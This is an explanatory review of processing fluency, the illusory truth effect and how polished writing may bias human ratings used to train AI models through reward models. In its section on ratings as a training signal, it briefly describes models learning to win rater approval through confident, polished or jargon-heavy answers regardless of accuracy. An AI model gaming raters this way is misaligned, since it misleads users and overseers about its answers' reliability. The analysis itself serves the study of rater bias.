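# Processing Fluency, the Illusory Truth Effect and Human Ratings of Polished AI Text

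## What are processing fluency, the illusory truth effect and rater bias?

Processing fluency is how easily a reader takes in and understands something. People tend to judge a statement truer when it is easy to process. One example is the illusory truth effect, the tendency to judge repeated statements truer than new ones. Fluency may also matter for artificial intelligence, because developers ask people, known as raters, to judge AI models' answers, and then use those judgements to evaluate and train models. If raters judge well-written answers to be more accurate than they are, their ratings are biased, and processing fluency is one possible cause.

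Suppose someone asks a model why summer in Europe is warmer than winter, and the model answers: "The Earth travels around the Sun in an ellipse. In July it comes closest to the Sun and receives the most heat; in January it is farthest away, and temperatures fall." This is false, because the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January and the seasons come from the tilt of its axis. Another model makes the same mistake in worse prose: "Around Sun the Earth it travel in ellipse. July is when closest it comes to Sun and most heat receiving, January farthest away it is and temperature are fall."

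The two answers make the same claims and are equally wrong, so a rater scoring them for accuracy should give them the same mark. A rater who has forgotten the astronomy might still put the well-written one higher. It may seem more plausible because it is easy to read, or the rater may reason that people who write well usually know their subject, or may give up on the clumsy version halfway through. Only some of these explanations involve processing fluency.

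### Ease of processing and repeated statements

*Fluency shapes evaluations* (Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo, 2025) describes processing fluency as the subjective experience of ease or difficulty in mental work such as perceiving, recalling and deciding. Psychologists call difficulty in processing disfluency. Perceptual fluency is ease of perceiving the physical form of a text. The same words are easier to perceive in black print on white paper than in pale grey print. Conceptual fluency is ease of grasping what a text means. A plain sentence about a mortgage is easier to grasp than the same point in the language of a contract, even in the same typeface.

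Fluency depends on the reader as well as the text. A paragraph about enzymes is easy for a biochemist and hard for most other people, and a reader who expected a struggle may find a moderately hard page surprisingly easy. People also don't always notice when something is easy to process. Winkielman and colleagues contrast a badly worded recipe in a hard-to-read font, which feels like work, with a familiar face, which people recognise quickly without noticing any ease. Asking readers how easy a text felt may therefore miss some of their fluency. Readers can also interpret the same ease in opposite ways, as a sign that the writer is skilled or that the writer is unintelligent.

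In the exposure phase of an experiment on the illusory truth effect, participants encounter a list of true and false statements, usually trivia. In the test phase, minutes or weeks later, they judge the truth of a mix of old and new statements. If the experimenters choose at random which statements to repeat, a higher average truth rating for the old ones must come from the repetition. The effect is modest. Many psychologists attribute it to ease, since a statement is easier to process the second time, but they disagree about why ease should count as a sign of truth. Repetition is only one source of ease, and Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, note more generally that statements are more likely to seem true when they feel easy to perceive.

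A rater usually reads each AI answer once, so the illusory truth effect in its strict sense, which depends on repetition, hardly arises. But good writing might still make an answer seem truer by making it easier to process, as repetition does.

### Two meanings of "fluency"

Researchers in language technology use "fluency" differently, to mean a property of the text. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) defines it as whether individual sentences are "grammatically correct and well-written". ("LLM" stands for large language model, and "NLG" for natural-language generation, the production of text by software.) Evaluators in this field score fluency separately from truth. For example, *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) names fluency and correctness as the two important criteria for systems that answer questions.

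A text can be fluent in one sense but not the other. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) includes instructions for an AI judge that compares answers for fluency. Under these instructions, "a factually wrong sentence can still be fluent if it reads smoothly", and the judge must not count technical language as non-fluent merely because it is harder to understand. In psychology, language that is harder to understand is disfluent by definition. "Me hungry" is the reverse case, ungrammatical but very easy to process. "Polish" is a better name for the properties of the text itself, such as correct grammar, smooth phrasing, clear structure and tidy layout, so that "fluency" can refer only to the reader's experience.

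Differences in basic polish have become rarer. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found that researchers who use human judges to evaluate dialogue systems now use fluency, in the language-technology sense, as a criterion far less. This is probably because nearly all modern models write well. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) found that poor explanations by language models mostly failed because they were not concise, and only rarely because of word choice or cohesion. The clumsy answer about the seasons is therefore an extreme case, and raters today more often compare two grammatical answers that differ in structure, length and layout.

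### How ratings become a training signal

The simplest way to collect a rating is to show one answer and ask for a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a sample five-point scale on which a 5 means "correct, clear, and notably helpful" and a 2 means "partially correct but confusing or incomplete". The scale combines correctness and clarity in one score, so the score alone cannot show which of them influenced the rater.

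Developers more often use pairwise comparison, in which the rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. People find this easier than writing an ideal answer. Some forms let the rater mark how strong the preference is, but developers commonly reduce the response to a winner and a loser before training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey with the same title as Lambert's book, gives an example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on many models. Two models were asked who the South African president is. One replied "Jacob Zuma", and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa in full sentences and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer, more cautious and better phrased, and the label "preferred" does not show which of these qualities led to the choice.

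From many such choices developers train a reward model, a program that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. The usual method assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predicted chances fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. Developers then train the model that writes the answers to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

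No step in this procedure compares an answer with the facts, unless the rater does so. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is often not a correct one, only better than the alternative on the screen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Random disagreement among raters largely averages out over many comparisons, but a leaning that most of them share does not, and the reward model learns it as though it were quality. (For mathematics and other tasks with checkable results, developers can reward correct answers directly.)

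A reward model's bias is weak evidence about human raters, whose preferences need to be measured directly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports tests using pairs of answers that differed in a chosen feature. Reward models favoured jargon and vague statements much more than human judges did. Their preference for structured answers was the closest to that of the human judges, with an average error of about 15%.

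### Effect sizes

Psychologists usually report how strongly something affects a judgement as an effect size, which lets them compare experiments with different rating scales. The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average. Suppose 20 raters score the accuracy of the smooth answer about the seasons on a seven-point scale and average 4.6, while another 20 score the clumsy one and average 4.2. If the standard deviation is 1 in each group, then d = (4.6 − 4.2) / 1 = 0.4. With a standard deviation of 2, the same difference would give a d of 0.2.

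Small samples make d slightly too large on average, and a variant called g corrects for this. In the example, multiplying d by 1 − 3 / (4 × 38 − 1), where 38 is the number of raters minus two, gives a g of 0.39. With a few hundred raters, d and g are practically the same.

If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that a randomly drawn score for the smooth answer is higher than a randomly drawn score for the clumsy one about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. If raters in a pairwise comparison also split 61 to 39, a reward model that fitted the split exactly would score the smooth answer about 0.45 higher than the clumsy one, even though both are equally false.

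### From polish to a higher rating

The processing fluency explanation of rater bias has three steps. Polish makes a text easy to process, that ease makes its claims seem truer or its author seem more competent, and that impression raises the rating. Each step needs its own evidence, since any of them could be false even if the others are true.

Researchers could test whether polish makes text easier to read by measuring reading times or asking readers how much effort it took. Correct grammar and a sensible order of ideas very likely help. But a polished answer can also be long and full of technical terms, and then it may take more effort to read than a blunt two-line reply.

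The experiments on truth and repetition can show that ease of processing affects judgements of truth, typically for short statements, but they do not test whether AI text is easy to read. How much belief then affects a rating depends largely on the task. A rater who must check every claim against a source may find an answer plausible and still mark it down, and a rater comparing two poems hardly needs an opinion about truth.

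Even if all three links hold, a sizable effect in a truth experiment could translate into only a small effect on ratings. In a simple linear model where polish affects ratings only through this chain, the total effect is the product of the three separate effects. In a hypothetical case, polish raises ease by 0.5 standard deviations, each standard deviation of ease raises perceived truth by 0.4 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of perceived truth raises the rating by 0.5. Polish then raises the rating by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.1 standard deviations.

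A strong preference for polished answers would not prove that raters believe those answers more because they are easier to read. Winkielman and colleagues review evidence that people like what they process easily. That liking could raise an overall score without changing anyone's belief about the facts. Lambert observes that longer answers can feel more thorough or even trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly. But longer answers generally take more work to read, so if raters prefer them for their length, ease is probably not the reason.

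### Bias and legitimate preference

A rater who must say which answer is better overall can reasonably count clarity. Lambert objects to the view that training on human preferences is "just style", because people value style and the way someone presents information is part of what they convey. The preference for clear writing becomes a bias when polish changes the judgement of something it has no bearing on. For example, a rater can legitimately prefer the smooth answer about the seasons as a piece of writing, but would be wrong to mark it as more accurate than its twin.

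This distinction is less clear in practice. A garbled sentence may leave a reader unsure what it asserts, and a lower mark for accuracy then reflects missing information. A fair test therefore needs two versions that readers understand equally well, one of which takes more effort to read. Raters who cannot check the facts may also be reasonable in treating good writing as a sign of accuracy, provided that well-written answers are right more often. They make an error when they give it more weight than that relationship justifies.

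A rater's choice between a polished false answer and a clumsy true one is even harder to interpret. A rater who picks the false answer may have believed it, or may have noticed the error and preferred the answer anyway because it was better written. Processing fluency would explain the belief but not the decision to overlook a known error, and both produce the same label in the training data. A separate accuracy score should help distinguish them, but only if raters keep their criteria separate. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues note that human evaluators typically lack specific training and are left to decide the exact criteria themselves. In the evaluation that *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes, evaluators merged several criteria into a few overall impressions and judged dense answers with many references to be good whether or not the references were credible. Even a score labelled "accuracy"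 may therefore reflect a general impression.

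## How much truer do repeated statements seem?

People who have seen a statement once before rate it truer by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations on average, according to the two main meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many experiments). The direction of the effect is well established, but its size is less certain because many experimenters left out the figures needed to calculate it and results differ greatly between experiments.

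### The first experiment

In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) gave participants 60 statements about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects. The researchers chose plausible statements that few college students would know. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) quotes two of them: "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", which is true, and "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials", which is false because the capybara is a rodent.

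In three sessions held two weeks apart, participants rated how certain they were that each statement was true or false. Only some of the statements were repeated in the later sessions.

Ratings of the repeated statements rose over the three sessions, whether the statements were true or false. Ratings of the other statements stayed the same, so practice with the task cannot explain the rise.

Hasher and her colleagues concluded that people judge whether a plausible statement is true partly by how often they have met it. As Bernstein (2005) points out, they did not explain the result by processing fluency. Other psychologists added that explanation later. The experiment is therefore direct evidence about the effect of repetition, but it bears only indirectly on whether statements seem truer when they are easier to process.

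### The average effect

Researchers can measure the effect in two ways. They can compare a person's ratings of the same statement at the first and second encounter, or they can compare old and new statements in the same test phase. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, combined 51 studies and found an average d of 0.39 by the first method and about 0.5 by the second. (Later papers quote the second figure as 0.49, 0.50 or 0.53.)

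*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) drew on far more data, with 366 effect sizes from 182 studies published between 1977 and 2025 and 31,184 participants. It used only comparisons of old and new statements from experiments in which participants had encountered the old ones once before the test. The average effect was g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

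That figure includes a correction for small-study effects. Small studies give noisy results, so if researchers publish mainly significant findings, the small studies in print will be the ones that happened to find a large effect, and the average will be too high. Ye and colleagues found signs of this, as small studies reported larger effects than big ones, and small studies with non-significant results were scarce.

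They corrected for the pattern with a method known as PEESE (precision-effect estimate with standard error). In its simplest form, the analyst fits a line that relates each study's effect to the square of its standard error (SE), a measure of how imprecise the result is:

expected g = b₀ + b₁ × SE²

The standard error shrinks as a study grows, so b₀, the corrected estimate of 0.37, is the predicted effect in an infinitely large study, where the standard error would be zero. If b₁ were 4, the line would predict an effect of 0.37 + 4 × 0.25² = 0.62 for a small study with a standard error of 0.25, but only 0.38 for a large one with a standard error of 0.05.

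The correction is uncertain. Small studies may sometimes find larger effects for a good reason, such as closer supervision of participants, and the correction would then remove a real difference. Ye and colleagues also warn that it becomes less accurate when studies differ widely, as these do. Their first draft had no such correction, and a statistical reviewer objected that the estimates were probably inflated and recommended PEESE (*Peer Review File*, 2026).

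Dechêne and colleagues made no comparable correction in 2010, and the 2026 analysis also covers many experiments with news headlines, which show a smaller effect. The fall from about 0.5 to 0.37 therefore does not mean that repetition has become less persuasive.

Both teams also lacked some of the data they needed. Calculating an effect size requires a standard deviation, and 23 of the 51 studies in the 2010 analysis reported none. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, had planned a new meta-analysis but decided that missing data made a valid one impossible for the literature as a whole. They instead made a systematic map, a searchable catalogue of what researchers had done and how they had reported it.

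Ye and colleagues filled the gaps with typical values from other studies. They estimated the standard deviations for 136 of the 366 effect sizes. For 282, they estimated the correlation between participants' ratings of old and new statements, which is needed to calculate the effect size when the same people rate both. When they replaced the typical values with the lowest and highest that other studies had reported, the average effect size stayed between 0.35 and 0.44. The missing numbers therefore make little difference to the average, unless many of them lie outside the range that other studies reported.

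The choice of studies can matter more. The Truth Effect Database (TED) contains individual responses from 56 studies with 12,002 participants. *An overview of TED* reports an average effect of g = 0.70 (0.56 to 0.84), almost twice the figure from Ye and colleagues. The TED analysis includes only studies whose authors shared their data and does not correct for small-study effects, so its average does not represent the whole literature well.

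TED is more useful for showing how large the effect is in a single judgement. Repetition raised ratings by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a little under half a point on a six-point scale. The same increase looks larger in standard deviations because TED's effect sizes compare people's average ratings over many statements, and averaging removes much of the variation between judgements.

In some experiments, participants say only whether a statement is true or false. TED's statistical model of those experiments implies that a typical participant calls a typical new statement true about 50% of the time and a repeated one about 65% of the time, so repetition can change people's verdicts. The 1977 experiment could not show this as clearly because participants rated their certainty on a scale, and a higher average might only mean that people who already leaned towards "true" had become surer.

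### Weaknesses in the evidence

Henderson and colleagues catalogued 181 studies from 93 papers and theses. Of the 129 studies that reported an overall test of the illusory truth effect, 124 (96%) found it. That rate is suspiciously high because, even if the effect were real in every study, the studies would have needed an average 96% chance of detecting it, and estimates of that chance for psychology in general are below 50%. Most of the researchers gave no reason for their sample size, and the samples ranged from 12 to 1,478 people.

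One explanation is that researchers did not publish their failures. But Henderson and colleagues found a similar proportion of positive results among unpublished studies, so journals' preference for positive findings may not fully explain the pattern. Researchers can also try several measures or analyses and report the one that gives a positive result.

Preregistration, or recording the hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data, makes this harder. Only 15 of the 93 papers included a preregistered study, and several of those plans lacked detail. Researchers had many methods to choose from, since they used 55 tasks or combinations of tasks in the exposure phase and 19 measures of truth. Outsiders could seldom check the results, because Henderson and colleagues could open the raw data for only 17 papers, and only three papers included a repeat of someone else's experiment.

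Ye and colleagues reached a similar verdict on the studies in their own analysis. They had concerns about selective reporting in 138 of the 182 studies, mainly because the researchers had not preregistered their plans. Ye and colleagues did not preregister their review either. Studies with a low overall risk of bias did not differ significantly from the rest in effect size. The estimated difference was 0.12, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.26, so a moderate difference remains possible.

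These weaknesses are more reason to doubt the effect's size than its existence. Selective reporting distorts small studies most, and the most precise studies in Ye and colleagues' data cluster around the corrected average, which is well above zero.

### Variation between experiments

The interval from 0.30 to 0.44 describes uncertainty about the average effect, but effects in single experiments vary far more. Ye and colleagues' estimates imply that, after allowing for chance, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.45. If they follow a bell curve, 95% lie between roughly −0.5 and 1.25, and about a fifth are below zero.

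Some of this spread may come from the calculation, because standard deviations differ between studies. Some comes from differences in the experiments, such as what participants did when they first read the statements and whether anyone told them which were false. The features that Ye and colleagues recorded accounted for about 37% of the variation between studies. The table gives their averages for four of these features.

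| Feature | Type | Average g | 95% interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Standard statements, mostly trivia | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| | News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| | Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.73 | 12 |
| Wording | Same words | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.44 | 350 |
| | Same meaning in other words | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.91 | 16 |
| Delay before test | None | 0.46 | 0.35 to 0.56 | 135 |
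| | Minutes to one day | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.43 | 138 |
| | Two days to a week | 0.36 | 0.21 to 0.50 | 47 |
| | More than a week | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.44 | 41 |
| Actual truth | True | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.56 | 83 |
| | False | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.42 | 81 |
| | Neither, such as opinions | 0.31 | 0.12 to 0.49 | 12 |

These averages do not adjust for other differences between the experiments. Headline studies, for example, may also use different tasks or delays from trivia studies. Ye and colleagues therefore tested each feature again while holding the others constant, and the comments below are based on those tests.

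Headlines showed a significantly smaller effect than standard statements. Ye and colleagues suggest that researchers choose trivia because hardly anyone knows the answers, but do not always choose headlines for that reason. Readers may also be more careful with anything that looks like a social media post. Three quarters of the studies in Henderson and colleagues' map used trivia, so the overall average mainly reflects the effect for trivia, and even switching to headlines appears to cut that effect by more than half.

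A paraphrase repeats a statement's meaning in different words, so familiarity with the exact wording can hardly explain why it seems truer. This suggests that conceptual fluency, or some other effect of having met the idea before, plays a large part. The evidence that paraphrases work better than exact repetition is much weaker, because the higher figure for paraphrases comes from only 16 effect sizes and the difference was not significant.

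The effect did not fade steadily with time. In the adjusted analysis, it was smaller after a delay within the same day than after two days to a week (p = 0.023). The published interval for this comparison, −0.37 to 0.03, includes zero, which contradicts the p value; the upper limit should probably be −0.03. No other delays differed significantly. Evidence about long delays is scarce. Henderson and colleagues found that only 12 of 220 tests took place more than a month after exposure.

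Whether the statements were actually true made no significant difference either, although the unadjusted average was somewhat higher for true statements. If repetition raises belief in true and false statements by similar amounts, it makes people more likely to answer "true" but no better at telling true statements from false ones.

### The effect of further repetitions

Most experimenters show a statement once and then test it, but Hassan and Barber studied the effect of many exposures. In their first experiment, 51 people read obscure but true statements, such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days". Each statement appeared for four seconds, and participants then rated how interesting it was. Some statements appeared once and others three, five, seven or nine times, in random order. A week later, the participants rated the truth of these statements and an equal number of new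 ones on a six-point scale.

New statements averaged 3.76, those seen once 4.27 and those seen three times 4.51. Further exposures made little difference, with averages of 4.49 after both five and seven exposures and 4.69 after nine. A second experiment, with 57 people, went up to 27 exposures. New statements averaged 3.64, rising to 4.26 after one exposure and 4.78 after nine, then 4.72 after 18 and 4.87 after 27. The 18 exposures after the ninth added only 0.09 of a point.

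Hassan and Barber describe the pattern as logarithmic, which means that ratings follow a curve of this form, where n is the number of earlier exposures:

truth rating = a + b × log(n + 1)

On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of n + 1 adds the same amount, so the steps from no exposures to one, from one to three and from three to seven should be equal. In the first experiment those steps were 0.51, 0.24 and −0.02. The curve fitted better than a straight line, the only alternative Hassan and Barber tested, but the averages levelled off faster than a logarithm would. Both experiments show that the first exposure adds most and that later ones add progressively less, but they don't establish the exact shape of the curve.

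The effects were also unusually large. A single exposure raised perceived truth by about 0.7 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.8 in the second, roughly twice Ye and colleagues' average. Hassan and Barber chose statements whose truth was hard to judge, which they expected to strengthen the effect. Their samples were small, and about two thirds of the people who had agreed to take part dropped out or failed attention checks.

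Repeating a claim in a persuasive text can also reduce belief in it. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback, who wrote a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme that repeated the claim that microcredit had reduced poverty up to seven times. The results suggested that repetition made the claim more believable but also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them, which lowered their belief. Readers have little reason for such suspicion when they read a list of trivia.

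### Differences between people

Repetition may not make statements seem truer to everyone. In *An overview of TED*, the average effect on rating scales is 8% of the scale, and the standard deviation between people is 10%. If individual effects follow a bell curve, repetition makes statements seem truer to nearly four people in five and has no effect or the opposite effect on the rest. The true-or-false experiments give almost the same proportion. The effect varied more between people than between experiments, and much more than between individual statements.

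Researchers have had little success in predicting who is affected. Ye and colleagues note that cognitive ability and thinking style seem to have little influence. Hassan and Barber found a larger effect in older participants in their first experiment, but this is weak evidence because the experiment had only 51 participants.

In TED, people also differed more when the test took place on the same day (a standard deviation between people of 0.11) than when it came later (0.08). Perhaps some participants realise, soon after reading a statement, that it feels familiar only because they have just seen it, and discount the feeling, while others do not.

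TED's model estimates how much people differ within experiments, but it cannot show whether the same people are susceptible every time. Someone who shows a large effect in one experiment may be generally prone to it, may have been tired that day, or may have tried to remember earlier answers instead of judging each statement afresh. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to test the same people on several occasions with different statements.

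## Do clear print, rhyme and plain wording make a statement seem truer?

Statements seem slightly truer in clear print than in faint print, and sayings seem truer when they rhyme. Concrete wording appears to make little or no difference. These findings are more directly relevant to AI text than the illusory truth effect is, because that effect depends on repetition and raters usually read an AI answer only once.

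### Clear and faint print

If repetition makes statements seem truer by making them easier to process, other things that make them easier to process should have the same effect. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested this by changing the colour of the text. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white computer screen. Half named well-known cities and half named obscure ones. Some appeared in blue or red, which stood out clearly, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read.

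The students called the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clear ones significantly more often. A statement's colour is no evidence of whether its geography is right, and the students saw each statement only once, so repetition cannot explain the difference. But the effect was small. Later researchers quote it as d = 0.13, about a third of Ye and colleagues' average for repetition.

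Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes a statement easier to process is also likely to make it seem truer. One experiment with coloured text cannot support such a broad claim. If all kinds of ease have the same effect, experiments on text colour can help predict how people will judge well-written prose. Otherwise, they may be of little use for predicting how people judge AI answers, since rating tools normally show all answers in the same clear print.

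Schwarz (2018) argues in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* that people are sensitive to how easy something feels but poor at telling where the ease comes from. In one of his examples, people who read exercise instructions in a difficult typeface expected the exercise itself to be more demanding. A reader could similarly take the ease of reading a claim as a sign that it is true, whether the ease came from the print or the wording.

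Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025) report in *Processing of veracity cues* that Unkelbach replicated the effect of contrast in 2007. They add that there is far less research on perceptual fluency than on repetition.

### Judgements of truth and beauty

In *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) expected conceptual fluency to matter most for judgements about content, such as truth, and perceptual fluency for judgements about appearance, such as beauty.

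If repetition affects truth ratings more than contrast does, the reason might be that people care more about conceptual fluency when they judge truth, or that experimenters chose a strong form of repetition and a weak form of contrast. Earlier experiments could not distinguish these explanations, so Vogel and colleagues varied both kinds of fluency at once and collected both kinds of judgement.

In their first experiment, 264 people recruited online read 28 trivia statements and rated how interesting each one was. They then judged 56 statements. Half were new, and half were rewordings of the earlier ones. For example, "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag" became "Brobdingnag was the second place Gulliver went to in his journeys". Because of the rewording, any extra ease was mostly conceptual.

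Vogel and colleagues showed half of the statements in each group at high contrast with their background, with a contrast ratio above 4.5, and half at low contrast, with a ratio below 1.5. The ratio compares the brightness of text and background, and runs from 1, when they are equally bright, to 21 for black on white. Half of the participants rated each statement from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and the other half rated it from "ugly" to "pretty", both on six-point scales.

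The second experiment addressed the possibility that people who knew they only had to judge beauty had stopped reading the statements, in which case repeated content could not affect them. Vogel and colleagues showed 102 new participants each statement for five seconds, removed it, and only then asked them to rate either its truth or its beauty. The participants therefore had to take in both the content and the appearance every time.

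| Experiment | Judgement | New content | Repeated content | Low contrast | High contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Truth | 4.09 | 4.52 | 4.26 | 4.36 |
| | Beauty | No significant difference | No significant difference | 3.44 | 4.44 |
| 2 | Truth | 3.79 | 4.61 | 4.08 | 4.32 |
| | Beauty | 3.38 | 3.54 | 2.82 | 4.10 |

In both experiments, repeated content raised truth ratings more than three times as much as high contrast did. High contrast raised beauty ratings by one point in the first experiment and 1.28 points in the second, but raised truth ratings by only 0.10 and 0.24, so its small effect on truth was not simply due to a weak contrast manipulation. The effects of contrast and repetition both differed between truth and beauty ratings, and these differences were statistically significant in both experiments.

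Effect sizes give a similar picture. When the same people see both kinds of statement, researchers often report d_z, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of individual people's differences. It is not directly comparable with the d or g of an experiment on separate groups. For a comparison of two conditions among n participants, d_z follows from F, the test statistic that Vogel and colleagues report:

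d_z = √(F / n)

In the first experiment, the effect size for contrast on truth judgements was d_z = √(8.37 / 132) = 0.25, where 8.37 is the F value and 132 is the number of people who judged truth. The same calculation gives 0.54 for repeated content. In the second experiment, d_z was 0.40 for contrast and 1.03 for repeated content.

Contrast affected judgments of truth more in the second experiment, where people did not know in advance what they would have to judge. Vogel and colleagues suggest that people who know the question can ignore features that seem irrelevant to it, but that these features are harder to discount once people have taken them in. If so, a rater who knows from the start that only accuracy counts may be less affected by appearance than one who reads an answer before seeing the questions. But the two experiments also differed in their participants and in the time limit,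 so the comparison is only suggestive.

Part of the effect may come from people being unable to read the faint statements, rather than from the effort of reading them. Text with a contrast ratio below 1.5 is barely visible, and some people may not have managed to read it in five seconds. Someone who could not read a statement would probably answer near 3.5, the middle of the scale. The average truth ratings were all higher than that, so such answers would lower the average for faint statements.

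Repetition is also an imperfect way to test the effect of conceptual fluency. People who saw an idea earlier in the session may grasp it faster, but they may also remember seeing it and treat that memory as evidence. So the large effect of repeated content does not show that good writing would make a new claim seem equally true.

If tidy layout works like high contrast, it may affect an AI answer's score for overall liking much more than its score for accuracy. This is an inference from the results, because Vogel and colleagues asked how pretty single sentences were, and a rater giving an overall score presumably cares less about looks than someone asked to judge only looks. Headings and lists may also make an answer easier to understand, because they show how its parts fit together.

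Vogel and colleagues caution that people may rely on contrast when nothing else distinguishes two statements. Outside the laboratory, people usually have other information, such as their own knowledge or the source of a claim, so contrast may matter less. Experiments that vary only the print could therefore overstate its influence on how people rate a long answer, which gives them much more information to use.

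### Rhyme

Rhyme changes how a sentence sounds but keeps its meaning much the same. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), in *The Keats heuristic*, collected 30 little-known rhyming sayings, such as "Woes unite foes". They replaced one word with a synonym to make two non-rhyming versions of each, in this case "Misfortunes unite foes" and "Woes unite enemies". Sixty students each read one version of every saying, ten that rhymed and twenty that did not. The students used nine-point scales to rate how comprehensible each saying was and how accurately it described human behaviour.

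The rhyming sayings averaged 6.38 for accuracy, compared with 5.15 and 5.33 for the two altered versions. When asked afterwards whether rhyming sayings describe human behaviour more accurately than others, all 60 students said no, and many seemed puzzled by the question. If raters are like these students, asking them whether style influenced their accuracy scores will not reveal much.

The students' comprehensibility ratings averaged 7.06 for the rhyming sayings and 6.83 and 7.11 for the others, with no significant differences. This complicates an explanation based on processing fluency. If rhyme made the sayings seem truer by making them easier to understand, the students should have rated the rhyming ones as more comprehensible.

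Fluency could still explain the effect of rhyme if rhyme makes words easier to perceive or anticipate without making their meaning clearer. A single rating may also be too crude to detect a small difference in ease. In 1999, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh proposed a different explanation, that people who lack evidence about a claim treat its beauty as a sign of its truth. They named this habit after Keats's line "beauty is truth, truth beauty". In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), they attributed a similar result to processing fluency.

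We cannot tell from the 1999 experiment which of these explanations is right, because the comprehensibility ratings were its only measure of ease. The same uncertainty applies to AI text. A rater might find an elegant answer more convincing because it is pleasant, even if a plainer one would be just as easy to read.

Rewording the sayings may also have changed more than their rhyme. "Variety prevents satiety" became "Variety prevents complacency", which is a different claim, since satiety means having had enough and complacency means being too satisfied with oneself. In another saying, "bad lenders" became "bad loaners", which sounds odd. Twenty students in a pilot test had noticed no differences in meaning, but small changes in sense or naturalness could still have lowered the ratings.

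The 2000 experiment included a better control. It also replaced a word in sayings that had never rhymed, changing "Fools live poor to die rich", for instance, to "Fools live poor to die wealthy" (Tonković and Marković, 2025, *Bez alata nema posla. Efekt rime u izrekama*). Rewording made sayings seem less accurate only when it removed a rhyme, so rewording alone did not explain the drop. The effect was weaker when the experimenters had warned participants to separate poetic qualities from meaning.

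Tonković and Marković repeated this design with 50 little-known Croatian sayings, 23 of which rhymed. Their 153 participants, aged 18 to 25, rated accuracy on a seven-point scale. Under ordinary instructions, the rhyming sayings averaged 5.28 in their original form and 5.04 after rewording removed the rhyme. Sayings that had never rhymed averaged 4.96 before and after rewording.

The result supports a rhyme effect in Croatian but suggests that the effect can be much smaller than in the 1999 experiment. Removing the rhyme lowered ratings by 0.24 of a point on a seven-point scale, or about 4% of the range, compared with about 14% in 1999. Tonković and Marković's t value for the Croatian comparison, which includes a second group that was warned about style, implies a d_z of roughly 0.25.

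Original rhyming sayings also scored higher than original sayings without a rhyme, but that difference is harder to interpret because the sayings differed in content, and some may have been wiser than others.

Tonković and Marković knew of only three earlier papers that directly tested the link between rhyme and perceived accuracy. Two were by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh. In the third, Filkuková and Klempe (2013) found that people rated rhyming advertising slogans as more credible than non-rhyming versions. People also rated the rhyming slogans as more original, more persuasive and easier to remember, so it is again unclear how much of rhyme's benefit comes from ease of processing.

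### Concrete wording

AI answers rarely rhyme, but they often differ in how concrete their wording is. In *Truth From Language and Truth From Fit*, Hansen and Wänke (2010) gave 46 people at a Swiss university 52 trivia statements in either concrete or abstract wording. One statement was "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson" in its concrete version and "The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens" in its abstract version. (Both are false, because Gotthold Ephraim Lessing wrote the play.) The concrete version uses "wrote", an action that a reader can picture, in place of "is by".

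Participants rated the concrete versions as more likely to be true, with a d_z of 0.48. That would be a large effect for such a slight change of wording, but with only 46 participants the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.78).

*The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements* (Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, 2019) repeated the experiment twice, each time with about five times as many people as the original. It was a Registered Report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data. Jochim Hansen, first author on the original paper, advised on the design and checked the English translation of the statements.

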